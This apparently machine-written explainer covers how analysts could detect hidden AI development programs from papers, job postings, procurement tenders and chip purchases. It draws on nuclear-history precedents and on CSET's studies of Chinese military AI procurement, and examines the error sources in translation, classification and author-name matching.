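# Detecting Hidden AI Programs from Publications, Hiring and Procurement

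## What is a hidden AI program, and what traces might it leave?

Detecting hidden AI programs from public records is a branch of open-source intelligence, which relies on information that anyone can lawfully obtain. Analysts gather research papers, patents, job postings, career histories and government tenders, usually with software, and search them for signs that a state or company is secretly building advanced AI. They reason that a large technical effort needs researchers, equipment and suppliers, and that dealings with them tend to leave records.

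Some of the interest comes from proposals for international limits on AI development, since a government that accepts a limit will want to know whether its rivals are complying with theirs. So far, though, analysts working with these records have mostly found units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, trying to buy AI systems, and Chinese buyers seeking chips that US export rules restrict. A PLA advertisement seeking an AI system is good evidence that the PLA is adopting AI, but weak evidence, perhaps none, that anyone is secretly working at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest general capability that AI systems have reached.

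### Four things that people call a secret AI program

An effort to develop advanced AI is a hidden AI program if someone conceals its existence, purpose or scale from people who are entitled to know about it or are trying to find out. This includes both laboratories that no outsider has heard of and famous ones that understate what they are doing. The secrecy need not be illegal. A ministry that secretly subscribes to a commercial chatbot does not have a hidden AI program, because it is not developing AI.

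The most completely hidden program is a secret state project whose existence is unknown to outsiders. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper on how governments could police a ban on such research, Scher (2026) compares this kind of project to a secret Manhattan Project. The state behind it is very good at security and may run data centers (buildings full of computers) that no inspector knows about. An analyst looking for such a project has no name or address to start from.

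Undisclosed work inside a known laboratory is a different problem. Outsiders know that OpenAI and DeepSeek build advanced AI, but they may not know that a particular project is under way or how big it is. The large number of public records about such companies is part of the difficulty, because a new hire or a large chip order fits their open work as well as it fits a hidden project.

An open program can also have a secret military use. The developer is public, and the model may be too, but a customer or purpose is secret. This counts as a hidden AI program if the developer is training new, more capable systems for the secret purpose, but not if an army is adapting a finished model to sort intelligence reports, which is adoption.

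The last case is the secret purchase of restricted chips, which are AI processors whose export to China, or to a particular Chinese buyer, requires a US license. A buyer who obtains these chips through a middleman is hiding a transaction, but may be using them for an ordinary purpose, such as video recommendations or a university computing course. Because the chips are one input to an advanced AI program, finding them with an unauthorized buyer is a reason to investigate further.

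Small groups fall outside all four cases. Scher's list of likely violators includes rogue academics and poorly funded researchers, who might be motivated by ideology. If they made any progress at all, it would probably be slow or come from a wholly new approach. They would leave few purchases to find, but some might publish their results on principle.

### What an AI effort needs, and where the need might show

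Developers train an advanced AI system by running enormous numbers of calculations over a large body of data, on many specialized chips at once, using methods that researchers have developed and tested. This takes people, ideas, chips, buildings with a power supply, and money. Each of these can leave traces in public records, but can also go unrecorded there.

| Need | Public records it may touch | What tends to stay out of them |
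|---|---|---|
| People | Job postings, career profiles, author lists and affiliations on papers | Internal transfers, recruitment by word of mouth, research done by AI systems |
| Ideas | Papers, patents, conference programs | Whatever the effort reads or discovers without publishing |
| Chips | Tenders, award notices, customs records in some countries | Private purchases, middlemen, rented computing power |
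| Buildings and power | Construction tenders, planning and grid applications | Work on closed military sites |
| Money | Budgets, contract values, company accounts | Classified budgets, shell companies |

People look like the most promising place to start, because there are few of them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research. The underlying estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. Software can track a list of tens of thousands of names. This advantage may not last, because Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement restricting such research comes into force. Copies of an AI system would leave no career histories or job applications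 to track.

Ideas leave a record only when somebody discloses them, and researchers in a hidden program can read everyone else's papers while publishing nothing. Testing ideas requires computing, which might reveal the work, but the early tests are small. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the innovations that went into the AI models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of those innovations with computing capacity equal to fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI processors. That corresponds to a total of roughly 10^21 operations, about a ten-thousandth of what the largest training runs used in 2024. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

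Many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, so pushing the frontier takes bigger tests and more chips. Scher regards data centers and chips as the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Government purchases of them can also appear in procurement records, such as tenders and award notices. A tender is a public invitation to supply goods or services to a government body, and an award notice is the published record of who won the contract, often with its value. Public buyers issue both, but a private company can order ten thousand processors without announcing it.

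A developer can also rent chips rather than buy them, which leaves a service contract, possibly in another country, instead of an equipment order. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China in mid-November 2026, and that the new measures covered chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. In the same story, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under license and that Chinese orders for it had been few. Bessent interpreted this as a sign that buyers had turned to Chinese chips, but some demand could also have gone elsewhere, and the order figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

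Data centers are easier to detect from above than through documents. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, discuss satellite images, including infrared images that pick up the heat of the chips, and measurements of electricity use. Construction tenders and applications for a grid connection can also point to them, sometimes before construction starts. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can learn the broad shape of each other's investment in computing and power without cooperation, but have no reliable way to learn in detail what the computers are calculating. A data center that trains a frontier model may contain much the same equipment as one that serves an existing model to customers.

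Money is the least specific need of the five. The value in an award notice gives a rough idea of scale, which is sometimes enough to tell a pilot project from a serious one. Bank records would be more useful. Wasil and colleagues suggest that financial institutions could flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, but that information would be for governments, and outside analysts could not see it.

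Verification specialists have not put much weight on papers, job postings and tenders. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers, and none is based on these records; the closest are customs data and financial intelligence. Scher's catalog of 28 mechanisms includes monitoring public research as part of a broader entry on intelligence gathering, and suggests that it might work against rule-breakers who are not trying to hide. It may therefore be less useful for finding a well-run secret project. But these works are about enforcing an agreement, under which inspectors might enter buildings and chips might report their own location. Without an agreement, those options are gone, and public records make up a larger share of the remaining methods.

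### Signals that appear and signals that disappear

These records can provide almost only indirect signals, which are traces that make the existence of a hidden program more or less likely without showing the program itself. A signal can be the appearance of something new or the disappearance of something familiar.

An unexplained order is the standard example of a signal that appears. Suppose a provincial engineering institute with no known AI work invites bids for two thousand AI processors. The order is odd only compared with what the institute should need, so the analyst first needs an estimate of normal demand. Wasil and colleagues describe the same comparison with customs data, where the warning sign is a surge in processor imports to a region far beyond what its declared facilities require. If the estimate is out of date, ordinary growth will look suspicious.

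Researchers who stop publishing are the standard example of a signal that disappears. An author who has published four or five papers a year for a decade and then publishes none may have joined a secret project, but may also have fallen ill, become a dean, moved to a company that does not publish, or begun to spell their name differently in English. A missing job page or a series of tenders that stops can also have several explanations, and sometimes these gaps appear only because the database has changed.

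A researcher's silence is harder to check than a purchase order, because an order is a document other people can reread, while somebody has to establish that the researcher's papers really are missing. But the silence is also harder to hide. A buyer can keep an order out of the record by not advertising it, whereas a researcher's earlier papers are already in libraries around the world. Hiding the researcher's departure therefore takes the effort of continuing to publish convincing work under that name.

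### Precision, recall and base rate

Three terms from statistics describe how well a search of this kind works, and smoke alarms can illustrate them. Suppose a block has 300 flats, each with an alarm, and over a year alarms go off in 20 of them. Two of those alarms are caused by fires and the other 18 by burnt toast. A third fire breaks out in a flat where the alarm does not go off.

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. In the block of flats, it is 2 out of 20, or 10 percent. A resident who hears an alarm can use precision to judge whether to run for the stairs.

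Recall is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 2 out of 3. The owner of the alarm that stayed silent during a fire would care much more about recall than about false alarms from toast. Improving one of the two measures often worsens the other, since a more sensitive alarm catches more fires but also goes off more often when someone is cooking.

The base rate is how common the target is among everything searched, which here is 3 flats out of 300, or 1 percent. It affects precision even though it is a property of the building, not the alarms. Identical alarms would work just as well in a block with as much burnt toast but hardly any fires, yet nearly every alert there would be false.

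Hidden frontier programs must account for very few of the tenders, papers and job postings that software can scan, so the base rate is low. Nobody can measure a monitoring system's recall, the share of hidden programs it catches, because nobody has a complete list of them.

### Does any agreement oblige states to declare their programs?

No. As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force requires states to declare frontier AI programs.

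The nearest thing is an arrangement that the United States and China reached in September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited the White House. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", super intelligence being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither has any means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan considers them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and non-binding, rather than arms control. Because the channel is for reporting that something has gone wrong, a government can use it faithfully without disclosing what it is building.

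The November meetings did not change this. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent added the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these accounts mentions a duty to report programs. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global AI regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

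The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, a scientific panel and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement among countries. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), which suggests that none existed yet. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but excludes national defense. The groundwork for checking declarations is also unfinished. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group that includes American and Chinese scholars, concludes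 that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing.

In nuclear safeguards, "undeclared" has a definite meaning because states report their nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can compare the reports with satellite images. States make no such reports about AI, so a state that secretly builds a frontier system today may alarm its neighbors but breaks no promise to declare it. An AI program could be undeclared in this sense only if states first agreed to report such programs.

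Chips are the exception, because exporting a restricted chip to China without the required license already breaks US law, whatever the buyer means to do with it. Searching tenders for restricted chips therefore means looking for signs of a specific violation, but someone looking for a secret laboratory has no such rule to go by and has to argue from the concealment itself.

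## Have publications, staff movements and purchases exposed secret programs before?

Publications have exposed a secret program in at least one case that mattered a great deal, and purchases probably have too. The evidence for staff movements is weaker. The best-known cases come from nuclear history. Governments worked hard to keep those programs secret, and archives and inspections have since shown who guessed right. In most of these cases, someone also had evidence from outside the public record. In one, the analyst already knew about the program and only wanted to learn what was in the bomb.

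### The missing fission papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. Splitting nuclei releases the energy of an atomic bomb. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941, when the war diverted most physicists to other work, and Flyorov tried without success to persuade colleagues and officials to restart it. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. This account comes from David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls retold it in The New York Review of Books in 1995.

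Flyorov was right about the Americans. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a study based on Russian publications, gives a slightly different account, in which fission papers were also missing from British and German journals, no new results appeared after the autumn of 1941, and Flyorov wrote to Stalin in mid-1942. All three countries did have uranium projects, but the German one never came close to a bomb. A reader who noticed the missing papers could reasonably infer that governments had made the subject secret, but could not reliably tell how far any of them had got.

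The inference depended on knowing how physicists normally behaved. When Leo Szilard, an early student of nuclear chain reactions, first proposed keeping such work secret, other scientists found the idea "entirely alien", according to Physics Today (1976). They would normally have published their findings. Nuclear physics was also still a pure science before the war, as Shamberg stresses, so commercial secrecy was unlikely to explain the gap in publications.

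War was a likelier explanation for the gap in American fission papers, since physicists who leave fission for radar also stop publishing on fission. The gap would be stronger evidence of a secret program if American physicists in other fields were still publishing as usual, but neither Peierls nor Shamberg reports that Flyorov made that comparison. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a related claim by the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin that the lack of any American response to Flyorov's own discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. The blog also offers an innocent reason for the lack of response, that the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany in 1939.

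Peierls doubts that Flyorov's letter would have been enough by itself, and Shamberg is firmer that it was not decisive. Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. In September 1941 its London office passed on a report of a British committee meeting that had concluded a bomb was possible within two years. Moscow also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee judged an atomic bomb feasible. By March 1942, before either of the dates given for Flyorov's letter to Stalin, Lavrenti Beria's secret police had summarized the British work in a letter to the Soviet leadership.

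Stalin distrusted the early reports because he did not believe such a powerful bomb was possible and suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste scarce resources. Beria had similar fears about the material from England. Flyorov's observation that fission papers had disappeared from American physics journals could have helped them judge the reports, because a false document planted in London would not explain the missing papers. But neither account shows that Stalin used it as a check, and Shamberg describes the letter as just one more item added to many reports from agents.

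The absence of papers was more clearly useful to someone who could act on it. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific and technical work in Soviet foreign intelligence, noticed the same gap and drew the same conclusion. He then asked intelligence officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find the centers where uranium research might be going on. His conclusion added no new evidence, because it rested on the same gap, but Soviet intelligence now had a specific question to send its agents.

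### The same reasoning with the wrong answer

According to one story, wartime German officials took a gap in American chemistry journals as proof that the United States had nerve agents. If the story is true, they inferred a secret program from missing papers, as Flyorov had, but were wrong. The story is weak evidence unless a wartime record supports it. Such a mistake is still easy to imagine, and Soviet physicists could have caused a similar one.

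Flyorov's method could have misled an American who was following Soviet nuclear physics in early 1942. The leading Soviet specialists had dropped the subject, and Igor Kurchatov, who later directed the Soviet bomb project, was working with a group that protected ships from magnetic mines. New nuclear papers would presumably have become scarce, and the American could have concluded that Moscow was building a bomb. The Soviet government did not establish a bomb project until February 1943.

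When the Soviet atomic bomb project began, people moved in ways that somebody familiar with the field might have noticed. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, recruited senior scientists including Abram Alikhanov, Yulii Khariton, Isaak Kikoin and Iakov Zeldovich, all from the institute that the physicist Abram Ioffe had founded in Leningrad. In September 1943 the Academy of Sciences elected Kurchatov a full member at 40, which was young by Soviet standards. Ioffe had pressed for the election so that Kurchatov would have a rank to match his secret job. An outsider might have wondered why Kurchatov was elected, but there were many plausible explanations.

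The project was also very small at first. Shamberg reports that Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. Even a perfect list of Soviet physicists would have shown only a couple of dozen people changing jobs, in a country where the war had already moved nearly everyone. The work expanded enormously after Hiroshima, with whole new industries and a closed city, but the first Soviet test in August 1949 still came as a surprise. In a foreword to Shamberg's study, the economist and Air Force colonel Raymond Franck writes that American planners had implicitly assumed the Soviet Union was about a decade away from a usable nuclear weapon. Peierls recalls that many Western scientists had known better, because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the purges cut off contact in 1937. These scientists had judged their colleagues' abilities rather than detected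 their work.

### A share price and the fuel of the hydrogen bomb

Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, had a narrower question than Flyorov's. He knew that the United States was developing a hydrogen bomb and wanted to know which metal it needed, but RAND's physicists would not tell him. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructs how he used a government yearbook to find the companies that produced the candidate metals, then got their share prices from a broker. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's share price had climbed. Alchian circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks" in January 1954, and RAND's management had him withdraw it within days.

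Lithium was the right answer. On March 1, 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb fueled with lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, and fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat. American officials offered specialists to treat the crew but would not reveal what the fallout contained, because they feared the Soviet Union would learn about the lithium.

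The details of the story are shakier than the result. The memorandum is lost, and everything about its contents comes from Alchian's recollections decades later. He remembered a share price of $2 or $3 in August 1953 that reached about $13 in December. Newhard went back to the newspapers and found something much less dramatic:

| Date | Price of Lithium Corporation shares |
|---|---|
| January 2, 1953 | $5.25 |
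| Mid-September 1953 (low for the year) | $3.50 |
| December 31, 1953 | $5.125 |
| February 26, 1954 (last trading day before the test) | $8.875 |
| March 23, 1954 | $13.125 |
| December 30, 1954 | $28.75 |

The price Alchian remembered from before the test was therefore from three weeks after it. He also recalled that the shares steadied once the bomb had worked, but they more than tripled between the test and the end of the year. He could still have seen the shares rise. They gained 46 percent between the September low and the end of December, and another 49 percent in January, so the strength of his evidence depends partly on when in January the memorandum was written.

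*Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) used an event study to test whether the share's rise in late 1953 was large enough to be meaningful. Struby took the share's average weekly return from January to July 1953 as normal, subtracted it from the return in each later week, and added up the differences. The last step is to compare this total with the movement that chance alone would produce, which grows with the square root of the number of weeks. In those first seven months, the share's weekly return typically differed by about 4.4 percentage points from the return predicted from the wider market, which amounts to a typical drift of roughly 17 points over fifteen weeks.

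By this measure, the Lithium Corporation's excess return passed the usual threshold of statistical significance in mid-November and mostly stayed above it until mid-December. The result is fragile. If the normal period ends in June instead of July, the weekly figures no longer reach the 5 percent level. If Struby adjusts for the general movement of the stock market, only one week remains significant in the weekly data, though the daily results are less affected. Including prices from after the test in the estimate of normal returns removes most of the significance before late March 1954. Struby fairly points out that a weak statistical test does not prove that nothing unusual happened, but an analyst who had to decide in January 1954 would have had only suggestive evidence.

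There was also an ordinary reason for the shares to rise. On November 30, 1953, the company reported that its revenue per share for the first nine months was eight times the previous year's. Manufacturers used lithium in greases and ceramics, and investors may have been responding to that demand. But the revenue could also have come from the bomb program. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, had agreed in 1951 to start producing lithium for possible use in a bomb, and by about 1961 it was taking more than half of all lithium production. Nobody published official figures for lithium consumption in 1954, so it is impossible to tell from the share price how much of the demand was secret.

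Alchian also had a short list to choose from. He named four candidates in a later interview, so a random guess would have had a one in four chance of being right. A guess could also have been better informed than that, because *Popular Science* had already called lithium "the H Bomb metal" in 1952, while admitting that its use inside the bomb was speculation.

The method worked best on small companies with one main product. Newhard left Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont out of the comparison because they were so large and varied that a secret order for one material would hardly have affected their share prices. The Lithium Corporation was small enough for an order from the bomb program to affect its share price. The method only helps if the analyst knows what the material is for. Before the 2003 war, US intelligence wrongly concluded that aluminum tubes Iraq had bought were parts for uranium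 centrifuges.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

Unlike Flyorov and Alchian, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can question a government and expect an answer. Under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, South Korea had to report its nuclear material and what it did with it. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* says that most analysts expected the country to follow these rules strictly, since it gained so much from a clean reputation. In 2004 it turned out that South Korean scientists had run several experiments without reporting them.

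The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) links open-source information to the disclosure of only one of the three experiments, though people sometimes treat the whole case as a success for such information. The agency made an inquiry based on open-source information, and on October 21, 2004, South Korea responded with details of a chemical method for enriching uranium that scientists had tried between 1979 and 1981. Enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The scientists had hoped to show that the method could reach 3 percent, enough for reactor fuel. From 700 grams of uranium powder, they got a very small quantity at 0.72 percent, which is barely enriched.

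The agency had been right to ask, though it does not name the publication or other source that prompted the question. South Korea answered more than twenty years after the experiment ended. The scientists had dismantled the equipment in 1982. Inspectors took swipe samples from the room in November 2004 and were still assessing South Korea's account when the report came out.

Physical traces revealed the plutonium experiment. In 1997 the agency found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the shielded rooms of a research reactor in Seoul. The sampling technique was fairly new there, so the agency treated the result with caution and did not raise it with South Korea until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and in March 2004 the government admitted that scientists had run a separation experiment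 in 1982, fifteen years before the agency first found the traces.

South Korea disclosed the third experiment itself. The agency had asked in December 2002 and April 2003 to visit a laser laboratory in Daejeon, and the government refused both times. It allowed a visit in March 2004 but no sampling, and still said the laser enrichment program had involved no nuclear material. In August 2004, in its first declaration under a stricter agreement, it reported that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They produced only about 200 milligrams, but some of it reached 77 percent uranium-235. The government said it had learned of the work only that June.

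These were small experiments, not a weapons program. Arms Control Today noted that the agency had found no sign of recent activity, and the agency's Board finished discussing the matter on November 26, 2004. Open literature also contributed to the agency's questions about undeclared experiments in Egypt in the same period.

The published trace in South Korea was useful because the agency could follow it up with a formal question and then with samples. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, argues that the agency's whole system works because it compares information from open sources with states' declarations and its own inspections. Independent analysts cannot demand a declaration, but they can sometimes find a second source. In 2024 analysts combined Chinese documents with satellite images to identify what appeared to be a prototype naval reactor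 near Leshan. Satellite images can show where a building is without revealing its purpose, which documents can describe even when they omit the location.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The correct inferences had several things in common. The subject was a rare specialty with few ordinary uses, few people or companies were involved, and the analyst knew what normal activity looked like. Usually a second source was available to confirm the conclusion. Alchian had no such source, and his case also has the weakest statistics. All of these cases are remembered because the inference was right. If another economist at RAND had wrongly picked beryllium, nobody would have written a journal article about it, so a handful of famous cases can't show how often the method fails.

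AI meets the first condition poorly. Before the war, fission research had no products, so a sudden need for secrecy suggested a weapon. AI researchers and chips have thousands of civilian uses. One secret customer could move a lithium company's share price, but Nvidia is much more like the DuPont of Alchian's day, and an order for several thousand processors would be too small a part of its sales to notice. Some narrower specialties may meet the condition better. For example, very few people have run the largest training jobs, and if an army research institute hired several of them at once, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

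The AI research community is still small enough for software to follow, but too big for one reader to know personally, the way Flyorov more or less knew the field of fission. Its size also means more researchers with similar names and more career changes unrelated to secrecy.

Publishing norms have probably changed the most. Physicists in the 1930s regarded secrecy as foreign to science, but AI companies routinely keep their best methods from competitors, so it is normal for a researcher to stop publishing after joining one. Inferring secret work from missing papers, as Flyorov did, would therefore reveal little about a leading company. It could still work where open publication remains the custom, for example if the members of a university department all stopped writing about one topic in the same year.

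Satellite images can be the second source for a large data center. But processors that have trained a secret model look the same afterwards as any others, so inspectors would find nothing like the plutonium particles in Seoul, which revealed what scientists had done in a room fifteen years earlier.

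## How does software turn papers, job postings and tenders into an alert?

Flyorov noticed the missing fission papers because he read the journals and knew what normally appeared in them. Software that monitors thousands of institutions has to do this work in separate steps. It saves documents, translates them, picks out the ones about AI, copies names and amounts into a table, and works out which names belong to the same person or company. It then compares the results with what is normal and issues an alert when the difference exceeds a set amount. Every step produces errors that carry over into later steps.

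The best-documented example of the early steps comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, picked 2,857 AI-related award notices out of a much larger set of Chinese military documents from 2023 and 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, used the same method to find more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposal. Both teams wanted to describe what the PLA buys and from whom, so their pipeline stops before the alert stage.

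### Collecting and translating

A crawler is a program that visits procurement sites, journal databases and job boards on a schedule and saves whatever is new. It needs to keep dated copies because the originals disappear. Employers take down job postings once they fill the position, and the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. Partly for that reason, they quote the requests without citing them, so outsiders have to ask CSET to check a quotation.

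Gaps in the collected data can be mistaken for real changes in activity. McFaul and colleagues lack a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so comparing all of 2023 with all of 2024 would exaggerate the growth in AI purchases. They instead compared May to December of each year and counted 1,039 notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024. They report this as a 16 percent rise, but the counts give 20 percent. If a website blocks a crawler for a month, every buyer on that site will seem to have stopped publishing notices, so the crawler should log its failures.

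Machine translation is more reliable for a paper's subject than for its authors' names. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Google Translate on the titles, abstracts and keywords of 65,241 Chinese physics papers, then measured how similar the papers were to one another in each language. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a program can sort translated papers by topic fairly safely. For authors' names, the study built its own pronunciation table of 8,105 characters instead of relying on Google Translate, because some characters have a special pronunciation in names.

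CSET used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate the requests for proposal into English. The analysts consulted the Chinese text when they reviewed the documents by hand. This sensible precaution requires the archive to keep the original text with the translation.

### Which documents are about AI?

CSET first uses a broad list of Chinese keywords to pick out documents that might concern AI. It then searches only the project titles, using one list of AI-related words and another of unrelated words. Separately, GPT-4.1-mini classifies each document using a fixed prompt that contains CSET's definition of "AI-related". If the title search and the model give the same answer, CSET accepts it. Otherwise, a person decides.

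The keyword lists, which McFaul and colleagues print in full, show how hard it is to sort titles by keyword. The AI-related words include "neural network" and "large language model", but also "data", "software", "server" and "experiment". The unrelated words include "equipment", "room" and "maintenance". A title such as "server equipment" contains a word from each list, and they do not explain which list takes precedence. The word 集群 can mean a computing cluster or a swarm of drones, so it is on the broad AI-related list, while 集群通信, the ordinary term for the shared radio systems that police and taxi fleets use, is on the unrelated list. The unrelated list also includes the English word "MailService", perhaps because a case-insensitive search found "ai" inside it.

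The definition is broad too. It covers anything that "may involve" developing or deploying AI-enabled systems, hardware that "may incorporate or enable" them, and the collection, processing or labeling of data. It leaves out medical systems. Six invented tenders show how much the count depends on this choice:

| Invented tender | AI-related by CSET's definition? | Asks for a working AI system? | Might supply frontier training? |
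|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition for a headquarters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-driving supply truck | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virtual-reality parachute trainer | Yes | No | No |
| Database of ship positions | Yes | No | No |
| 500 AI processors | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that reads hospital X-rays | No | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **1** |

A broad definition suits CSET's purpose of seeing the whole range of military interest in AI, but the 9,000 requests are not a count of AI systems, much less of frontier projects. Probasco and colleagues do not break the total down by technique or military task because some requests give too little detail and others cover several techniques.

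McFaul and colleagues checked a subset of documents by hand and describe the model's work as accurate, but they publish no error rate and no estimate of how many relevant notices the first keyword list missed. The missing estimate would matter more in a search for hidden programs than in a survey of suppliers, because an army institute that wanted to hide an order could call it "equipment for Project 27". That title contains none of the AI-related words and one of the unrelated ones.

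### Copying out names and amounts

GPT-4.1-mini also extracted the project title, the winner, the contract value, the other bidders and their bids from each award notice. Only 2,090 of the 2,857 notices gave a value, so any total in dollars leaves out about a quarter of the contracts.

Chinese tenders often state prices in units of ten thousand yuan (万元), so "300" may mean three million yuan. A program that drops the unit understates the price by a factor of 10,000, which can make a large purchase look trivial. It may also copy the buyer's maximum budget instead of the winning price. Comparing the extracted price with the losing bids would catch many of these mistakes, so it is useful to extract those bids too.

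### Is it the same Wang Wei?

Entity resolution means deciding whether two names in different records refer to the same person or organization. It is especially hard with Chinese researchers' names. The hundred most common family names cover about 87 percent of China's population, and people have no middle names to tell them apart. English-language databases make it harder by using Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, so "Wang Wei" can stand for 王伟, 王威 or 王维, among others. In the physics papers that She and colleagues studied, 81,177 distinct names in characters became 68,601 in Pinyin.

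The algorithm compares pairs of papers that list the same author name. It treats the two authors as one person if the papers share a co-author, the authors' affiliations are similar, the texts are very similar, or one paper cites the other.

Suppose a researcher named 王伟 at a university in Nanjing publishes with the same co-author in 2021 and 2023. The algorithm links the two papers through the co-author and correctly finds one person. In 2025 he publishes from an army institute, with new colleagues, on a new subject, and cites none of his old work. Nothing links this paper to the others, so the algorithm finds two people, one who stopped publishing in 2023 and another who started in 2025. The method therefore works worst on the moves that an analyst looking for hidden programs most wants to detect.

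She and her colleagues tested the algorithm on 80 pairs of names that two native speakers had checked. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 0.89 with characters and 0.88 with Pinyin. The Pinyin score is probably too high, because every test pair had identical Chinese characters. The test therefore didn't measure whether the algorithm could separate names like 王伟 and 王威, which are both written "Wang Wei" in Pinyin.

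Large databases contain both kinds of error. OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, credits one "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). That would be more than one a day for fifty years, so the record almost certainly merges many people. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found a researcher named Lijun Sun split across five OpenAlex identities. If a researcher stops publishing, a wrong merger can hide the change because namesakes' papers keep appearing under the same identity. A wrong split can make a researcher who is still publishing appear to have stopped.

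How common such errors are depends on the test. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which OpenAlex had an F1 of about 0.82, but a hand check of 100 authors for the same study found that 96 percent matched. The hand check covered only whether the papers listed under a name belonged to that author, so it would not have caught missing papers. Dates can also be wrong. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) tested OpenAlex on 900 Chinese scholars and found 162 papers with the wrong publication year. An error of a year matters little in a career total, but it can change the date on which a researcher seems to have stopped publishing.

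### Who owns the company?

Companies with entirely different names may have the same owner. The Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology (南京电子技术研究所) is a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (中国电子科技集团), a state-owned defense company, but nothing in its name shows this, so a program that counts names would list them as two suppliers.

McFaul and colleagues looked up every organization that had won at least two contracts on its website and in company registers. If an organization reported having a parent, they credited its contracts to the parent. This reduced 439 organizations to 338. They give the total number of winners as 1,747 in their appendix and 1,560 in their main text, presumably before and after the same merging.

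Among firms with a single contract, CSET looked up only those whose names began with the same four characters as one of the 338. Chinese company names often begin with a city and a brand, so this finds many sister companies in the same city. It would not link the Nanjing institute to its parent, because the institute's name begins with 南京电子 and the parent's with 中国电子. It can also suggest false links, as with China Electronics Corporation (中国电子信息产业集团), a different state-owned group whose name starts with the same four characters as the parent's. CSET used the shared characters only to decide which firms to look up, which is much safer than merging them automatically. But the procedure relies on what companies disclose about themselves, and a company set up to hide its owner will not disclose who that owner is.

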